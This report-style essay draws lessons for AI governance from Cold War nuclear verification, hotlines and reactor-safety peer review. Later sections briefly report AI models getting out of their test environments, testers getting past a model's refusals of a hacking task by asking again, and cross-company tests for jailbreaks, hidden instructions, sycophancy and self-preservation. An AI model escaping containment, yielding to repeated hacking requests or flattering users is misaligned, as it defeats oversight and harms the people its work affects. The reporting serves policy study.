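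After each test, the teams exchanged their data, which matched well. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was the first treaty in which the two countries agreed to share data from their testing programmes.

The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had put the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out the irony, but the American ambassador to the talks said that neither side had a problem with the result. It was no cause for concern, because CORRTEX has a margin of error of about 30%, so a 140-kiloton test could easily read 163. Washington had previously called Soviet tests likely violations when their readings were above the limit, though measurement error could explain those readings too. The two governments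 now gave each other the benefit of the doubt, which could mean that trust had grown or simply that both wanted to finish the treaty.

The two governments completed a new verification protocol in 1990, after almost two more years of work. Among other things, engineers had to design devices that stopped the visitors' cables from picking up secrets about the bomb. The protocol gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it took effect on 11 December. Soviet methods were in use at an American test as late as 1992. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the comparison of methods with making the protocol possible, and the sequence of events supports this.

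Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that the Reagan administration used the dispute over measurement to put off a complete test ban. The Soviet Union had stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but Reagan refused. CORRTEX helped with the delay because it works only when the tester announces a test and allows a second hole to be drilled, so it cannot detect secret tests.

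More accurate seismic measurement was also within reach. If one kind of seismic wave gives a test's yield to within a factor of two, combining three independent kinds narrows that to about 1.5. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had placed its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But a Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued CORRTEX because discussing it used up time. Sharing safety information can therefore be a substitute for limits as well as a step towards them.

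Political trust, or at least a political thaw, came before the experiment. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and at Reykjavik in 1986 he and Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. His government also let the Natural Resources Defense Council put three seismic stations around its test site two years before the official experiment.

Among the scientists, though, trust seems to have come from the work itself. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that being able to put faces to them made a big difference. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a senior Soviet weapons scientist, who thought the most important result was that each side came to see the other as people like themselves. But the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History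 Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) describes tension among the Nevada workers over their Soviet guests, and most of the warmer memories come from people who later built careers or friendships on the cooperation.

### Laboratories and Nunn-Lugar

The Soviet scientists soon wanted to do more than measure tests. *Doomed to Cooperate* (Phippen, 2020) draws on an interview with Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986. Hecker recalled that over dinner after the Nevada test, a Soviet scientist told him they should be doing joint science experiments instead. In 1990, Soviet weapons scientists invited Americans to Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, secret cities that did not appear on Soviet maps.

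When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, its nuclear complex held about 150 tonnes of plutonium, and a bomb needs about six kilograms. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2016) reports that visitors found deserted laboratories, empty guard posts and scientists driving taxis. Congress had already passed legislation from Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that made $400 million of defence money available to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines, and helped move Soviet warheads out of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

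Under Nunn-Lugar, improving security inside the Russian nuclear complex was harder at first. The two governments began planning a storage facility for nuclear material in August 1992, but the work stopped in December 1993. Hecker recalled that Washington rejected most of his early proposals, while the Russian government feared that the Americans would learn too much.

The laboratories made faster progress by starting with unclassified physics, and theirs is the clearest nuclear case of safety sharing that led to riskier sharing. Their directors exchanged visits in February 1992, signed the first contracts that October, and ran a joint experiment at Arzamas-16 in September 1993. In 1994 the US Department of Energy let them work together on controlling nuclear materials. Within about two years, according to Los Alamos Science, the budget for this work rose from $2 million to $45 million, and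 the number of Russian institutes from one to eight. Each step was more sensitive than the one before and involved people who had already seen the others keep their word.

However, the Russian laboratories also needed money. In August 1993 Russian scientists complained to an American colleague that none had arrived, and warned that the United States was driving them "into the hands of the Chinese". A laboratory that can't pay its staff may cooperate with people it doesn't trust, so financial need probably explains some of the openness of the 1990s.

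Events after Russia's recovery support that reading. In 2013, a year before the annexation of Crimea, Moscow let the main Nunn-Lugar agreement expire and replaced it with a narrower one. In late 2014, it told American officials that it would end most remaining work to secure nuclear material in Russia. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* calls the American and Russian effort a success of more than two decades and names the conflict in Ukraine as a major challenge to it.

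The scientists still trusted one another after the programme ended, but their trust had not been enough to keep it going. Russian scientists who had agreed to edit a book with Hecker about the cooperation withdrew after Russia annexed Crimea, but they told him to use the articles they had already cleared for publication. In 2018, on the thirtieth anniversary of the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from the former Chelyabinsk-70 sent greetings to their American colleagues. By then, the two governments had ended nearly all of the scientists' joint work.

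Formal inspections lasted longer but also eventually stopped. The New START treaty of 2010 dropped a rule from an earlier treaty that had stationed inspectors permanently outside missile factories. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that this was partly because of cost and partly because the two countries trusted each other more. If they are right, a record of compliance led both sides to accept lighter checks, which is the kind of evidence sceptics ask for. Russia nevertheless stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could inspect the other to check.

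Cooperation with China had a similar history on a smaller scale. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s but stopped at the end of the decade, after American allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), China was a latecomer eager to learn from a far more advanced United States. The two governments agreed in 2011 to build a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered topics such as protection against nuclear terrorism.

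Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings preserve contacts that governments could use later, but the experts cannot make commitments for their governments.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

Rivals can also warn each other when something goes wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took about twelve hours to receive, decode and translate an important message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link. This hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones, partly because leaders are less likely to misunderstand a written message.

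Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. The hotline made both messages quick and clear, but the second is unlikely to have increased Johnson's trust in Moscow.

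A working hotline can even reduce trust if it carries evidence of bad faith. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter said publicly that this was untrue and that the invasion had changed his view of Soviet aims more than anything else during his presidency.

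The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 went further. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to warn the other at once of an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They also agreed to announce some missile tests in advance, and to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, when this could create a risk of nuclear war.

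Governments have announced tests more readily than they have admitted mistakes. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Brezhnev complained to Carter after the press reported the error. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missile launches, and the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War. Moscow was more open in October 1986, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda and it informed Washington the next day. Widespread criticism of its silence over the Chernobyl disaster months earlier may have made it more forthcoming. An incident channel for AI, such as the one the United States and China have announced, would face the same reluctance, because the most useful warnings are often the most embarrassing to give.

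The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 probably has the best record of the three. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships had followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided. The agreement prohibits simulated attacks and requires ships watching others to keep a safe distance. Captains use agreed signals to explain what they are doing, and officers from both navies meet regularly to review complaints.

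*A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Lynn-Jones, 1985) concluded that serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies became less common after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the two navies had around 150 ships in the Mediterranean and avoided a collision, although Soviet crews at times pointed their weapons at American ships. The navies' meetings under the agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. The agreement is still in force between the United States and Russia, though Russian jets have flown dangerously close to American ships since 2014.

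Neither navy needed to trust the other much to sign the agreement, because a collision would damage both ships and a captain can see at once whether the other ship is obeying. The rules made encounters safer for decades, but they did not settle what the navies were competing over, including where each could go. In February 1988, while relations were improving rapidly, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to pass through Soviet coastal waters.

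### Reactor operators

Companies that run nuclear power stations have built much more thorough systems for sharing safety information than governments have. They started after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and confused operators reduced the emergency water supply. A very similar failure had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there recovered in time, but nobody gave Three Mile Island a clear warning.

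In December 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share safety lessons and inspect one another's plants. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant for a peer review. The team watches people at work, questions them, and looks for weaknesses that the plant's own managers may have stopped noticing. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the grade with the company's chief executive.

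INPO's reports are confidential because staff speak more freely if their words will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But this also means the public cannot tell whether a company has ignored a warning. INPO relies on private pressure instead of public pressure. Chief executives hear, in front of their peers, how their plants compare, and a poor assessment from INPO raises the premiums that the industry's mutual insurer charges.

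*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the system. The title refers to the companies' shared fear that one more serious accident anywhere could close all of their plants. The book also shows how much INPO depended on the government regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left.

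Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Regulation became stricter over the same period, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone. Most of the companies had regional monopolies and, unlike AI developers, did not compete for customers, so sharing their mistakes gave other companies little competitive advantage.

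Fear of another accident led the companies to join INPO before they trusted one another. Insurance and the regulator gave them reasons to stay. They seem to have become more open over time, as they saw that others did not leak or exploit their reports.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 persuaded operators elsewhere to try something similar. The Soviet reactor had a design flaw that could make its power surge when staff inserted the control rods to shut it down. Soviet specialists had seen signs of this at other plants, but the staff in the Chernobyl control room did not know. In May 1989 operators from around the world met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Early exchange visits let staff from Soviet-built and Western plants see each other's plants. Such visits would have been very difficult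 a few years earlier, so here too the political thaw came before the sharing.

WANO copied peer review and confidentiality, but it had no worldwide regulator behind it and no comparable insurance scheme. The limits of this arrangement became clear in March 2011, when a tsunami about 14 metres high struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was designed for waves of less than six metres. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), belonged to WANO, but reviewers had concentrated on how well people ran plants and much less on whether a plant could survive an extreme natural disaster. TEPCO staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company did not act on the result in time.

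A separate warning from the United States also failed to reach Japan's plant operators. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US regulator ordered American plants to prepare to cool their reactors even after losing much of their equipment. American officials told the Japanese regulator about these measures, but it did not pass them on. A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had received and adopted the measures. The two governments were close allies, so distrust between them does not explain the failure.

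Later in 2011, WANO's members agreed to review plants more often and to include emergency planning and aspects of plant design. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the Ukrainian operator Energoatom moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre. Russian and Western operators stayed in the same association, but Ukraine was no longer willing to let the Moscow centre organise reviews of its plants.

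## Is it too late to agree on AI before it spreads?

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models, so an early agreement on AI as a whole is no longer possible, though one on a particular capability still might be. Each new capability starts in one or two laboratories and takes time to reach anyone else. It spreads when other developers learn to build it, when someone publishes a model that has it, or when armies and public services come to depend on it.

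### Who can build a frontier model?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Governments and developers disagree about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. CAISI, the American testing body, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was growing, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek rated its model roughly level with much newer American ones, and an independent index showed a steady gap. CAISI belongs to a competing government and DeepSeek has a product to sell, so neither is neutral. The disagreement would complicate any bargain whose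 terms depend on who is ahead, such as the one in *The IAEA Solution*, where the lagging state gives up one technology in return for knowledge of others.

Agreement is easier because few companies build the most advanced AI. The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed depended mainly on two governments. A limit on the most advanced AI would need agreement from perhaps half a dozen American companies, a few Chinese ones and their two governments.

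Time is a bigger problem. The first SALT negotiations took two and a half years. If negotiations over a new AI capability took as long and began the day an American company first showed it, Chinese developers seven months behind would have had the capability for almost two years before anyone signed. To be early enough to be useful, an agreement would have to name the capability before the first company reached it.

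### Models that anyone can run

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through the developer's service. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify these "open-weight" models.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options after publishing the weights. Nobody can recall a published model the way South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

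Several groups have estimated how long the best open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies a version of that index to hacking. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open model took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved.

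| Source | What it compares | Date | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Test scores | December 2026 | 93 days |

AISI gives a range because it ran two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground on hacking. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in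 general capability had widened slightly since October 2025.

These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests, which developers can prepare for, with private ones, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside services that may degrade them. The estimates also generally compare release dates, and a company may run a closed model internally for some time before releasing it. That adds to the time before everyone has the capability, but in those extra weeks only the company knows there is anything to negotiate about.

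Hardware slows the spread of AI less than it seems to. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips as the hardware for running it. Few people who download it can use it at home, but they can rent it, or a similar model, from a company that has the chips. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

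People who rely on open models would also oppose a ban on publishing powerful ones. Open models let a hospital or a bank keep its data on its own machines, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own model on top of a Chinese open one. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes two open letters from July 2026, one defending open-weight models and the other asking for control over the pace of AI development.

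Delaying the release of open models may be more realistic than banning it. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get something similar. Developers could promise to wait a fixed period before publishing any model that passes a stated hacking test. Outsiders could easily check this promise because they can see when a model is published. But the promise would achieve little unless the Chinese developers of the leading open models made it too.

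### AI in weapons and essential services

Military use is harder to measure because armies do not publish test results, but it is clearly well under way. Ukrainian forces fly drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Budgets, training and careers now depend on military AI, and Sean Watts found that weapons become harder to control at this stage.

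States can still agree early on limits to military uses of AI that armies have not yet adopted. The clearest example is the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 should stay under human control. Neither side gave up a system it was known to rely on.

Operators of essential services, unlike armies, gain nothing from hiding whether they use AI. A limit on their use of it would be more like ordinary safety regulation, which each country can adopt without waiting for its rivals. A power company that can't run its network without a model may resist a rule that requires switching the model off, so such rules are easier to adopt before companies depend on the models.

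### Could anyone limit AI that improves itself?

Fully autonomous self-improvement is the most important capability that nobody is known to have deployed. With it, an AI system would design, train and test its successor without people, and the successor would do the same. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research. People still direct that work, however. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

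A company could comply with a rule requiring human approval without any human understanding what its AI system is doing. If the system proposes 1,000 experiments a day and an employee spends 20 seconds approving each one, the employee gets through all of them in about five and a half hours. A rule based on the share of research that AI carries out would be no better, since the company would decide how to measure that share.

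A rule about timing would be easier to check because, unlike the ban on blinding lasers, it would not depend on anyone's intentions. A developer could promise that no new model will work on its successor until outside evaluators have finished testing it. The evaluators would need to compare the date they finished with the date the model first gained access to the company's research systems. If they had the permanent, employee-like access that Amodei proposed, they could find the second date in the company's own records.

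It would not catch a developer that kept a model secret from the evaluators, or a government that refused to admit them. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images do not show whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor model. The limit therefore looks feasible between companies under one government, but between the United States and China it would need forms of inspection that neither country has accepted.

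The limit also has to come soon, before companies depend on the systems it would restrict. Companies automate their research one task at a time, and each step saves them money. By the time a system can do the last task, the company will have organised its whole research programme around that system, and will have to give up much more to comply than it would while the system was still hypothetical.

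### Proposals for international red lines

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states would prohibit everywhere. The best-known appeal for such prohibitions, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began during the 2025 session of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 90 organisations and 300 prominent people supported it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and backed by robust enforcement.

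The organisers gave examples but did not insist on a list. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what a system does by itself, such as copying itself without permission. A government can obey the first kind of rule by giving an order, but to obey the second, a developer has to know what its system will do, and it may break the rule by accident. In 2026, several developers found that models had got out of their test environments, which none of the developers had intended.

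By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such red lines. The appeal attracted a broad coalition, but most of its supporters would not have to give anything up. The governments that would have to accept inspections and the companies that would have to stop had much more to lose.

### Promises that came under pressure

Developers can make conditional commitments without a treaty, promising to add a safeguard or halt once their AI reaches a stated capability. Like a state's signature on an early ban, these commitments provide little evidence about the developer until keeping them requires a significant sacrifice.

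The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 laid the diplomatic groundwork. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported it at a summit in England. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to work together to understand the risks. They accepted no limits, so no government has had to choose between the declaration and its own interests.

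Companies went further at the next summit. In May 2024, 16 of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would say what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models that did so well in AISI's hacking tests, also signed.

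By the time of the Paris summit, politicians had lost interest in AI safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes safety presentations that participants hastily arranged in hotels around the city while governments announced investments in the main hall. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* says this may be a sign that Britain wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley.

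Even so, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks by late 2025, though Zhipu had not. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best parts of all the others would have reached only 52%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores don't measure what companies did in practice. They do suggest that many companies kept the promise to publish, but far fewer said precisely what would make them stop.

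In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The episode shows how a company under commercial pressure can delay keeping even a promise that takes little effort, and can use vague wording to deny having broken it.

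An earlier set of pledges came under political pressure. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden's White House, including security testing and progress on information sharing. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the signatories whether they would continue. Only a handful publicly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made progress on testing and security, though it is unclear whether they did so because of the pledges. Failing to answer publicly doesn't break a pledge, but a company that felt bound by its pledge could easily have said yes.

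Anthropic kept a conditional commitment in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. Days earlier, however, it had narrowed the required security safeguards so that they no longer covered some threats from its own staff. The safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users, but they did not stop Anthropic from selling the model.

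### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a harder promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It would pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It offered published safety plans and regular risk reports instead.

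Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose the ability to do research on the best models. It had hoped that its policy would lead governments to write similar rules for everyone, but they mostly had not. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone.

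Critics replied that all of this was already known. Competition is the reason for making such a promise, and a company that drops it when competitors get close has promised to stop only when stopping would put it at little disadvantage. Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, thought the change was understandable and welcomed the public reports. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment when anyone had to act.

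Both sides have a point. Anthropic may still have cared about safety when it made the change, because in the models of trust described earlier, even a trustworthy player will race if it expects others to. But competitors have now seen that a company can drop a unilateral promise before the event it was written for, so they should trust the next one less.

Another weakness of the new condition is that it doesn't work in a close race. If three companies adopt it and are within a few weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, however dangerous their models become. If one pulls a year ahead, it can pause safely, but a pause was already easiest in that situation. To work in a close race, the condition would have to be that each company stops if the others do, and the companies would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Amodei's proposals that September, for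 outside evaluators and then coordination, follow from the same reasoning.

### Promises that nobody has tested yet

The two most prominent agreements of late 2026 are too new to have a track record. They also call for different actions by partly different groups.

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, many of them by video, on 9 November 2026. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories:

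- Six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- Ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- Four civil-society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company signed either. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the list of signatories. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

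The developers that signed promised to publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will also develop a common way to evaluate dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, put the less sensitive results in a public repository, and strengthen warnings about serious incidents.

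Most of this is about sharing safety information. The call names no capability at which a developer must stop, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. A public repository could still help build trust, because competitors and foreign governments could read the same results. Its value will depend on whether developers submit results that embarrass them and on who decides what is too sensitive to publish.

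The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are even more modest. Under them, developers and the businesses that deploy AI should share proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the event, but The National reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

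The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a narrower membership and a firmer schedule. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed it on 29 September 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also ensures that they do not break into other systems.
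2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and some are planning a joint standards body. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, contrasts this self-policing with the president's June order, which set up voluntary government review of models before release.

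On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are to be in force by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

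These dates make the accord easier to check than most earlier promises, because outsiders can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They will learn less about what the auditor finds, since the reports go to the company's own board and nothing in the four layers requires the company to show them to competitors or the public. Google would still have to trust OpenAI's claim that its controls work, or guess from whether another model escapes.

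A company could also meet both deadlines without delaying a model. The accord will come under pressure when an auditor reports a serious fault shortly before a launch, while a competitor's model is already on sale. If the board then holds the model back, and the competitor can find out why, the delay will provide evidence of commitment that the signatures could not.

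## What do competing AI developers tell each other about safety?

Under the White House accord, auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so developers need another way to learn from one another's mistakes. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

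### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025, all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what the agreement should cover.

Members may share three kinds of information. They can report weaknesses, such as a "jailbreak", which gets a model to ignore its safeguards. They can warn of threats, meaning people trying to steal or manipulate models. And they can describe "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act on its own. This last kind is the most sensitive because it also shows how advanced the company's model is.

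The agreement limits what the recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as designing tests, repairing safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may use a competitor's jailbreak to fix its own model but not to make a better product. This rule is reasonable for jailbreaks but harder to apply to news about capabilities, because executives who learn that a competitor is ahead can't forget it when they decide how fast to move.

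Outsiders know very little about how members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared the information it covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It didn't give the number of reports or describe a particular case, so one company might be supplying nearly everything while the others only read it. The full agreement is not public, and *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, points out that this makes it unclear how anyone would enforce it, if at all. The comment adds that a private channel has an advantage because a company's lawyers may let researchers send a finding to competitors but never let them publish it.

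The most specific report of members using the Forum is the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. According to the April 2026 article, the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Such copying can produce powerful models without safeguards, but US officials also estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Companies sacrifice little by helping each other against a common competitor, so this is weak evidence that they would share a warning that hurt them.

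The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body that something has gone wrong. It argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a problem also obliged them to tell a regulator. INPO, the American reactor operators' institute, keeps its reports confidential for much the same reason. But INPO can inspect plants, while the Forum's agreement depends on what each company chooses to share.

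### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. They tested the models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could run its tests.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's tests covered invented facts and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions. Anthropic's tests included checks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, and willingness to help with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each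 other's AI systems* reports that the tests found flaws in both companies' models.

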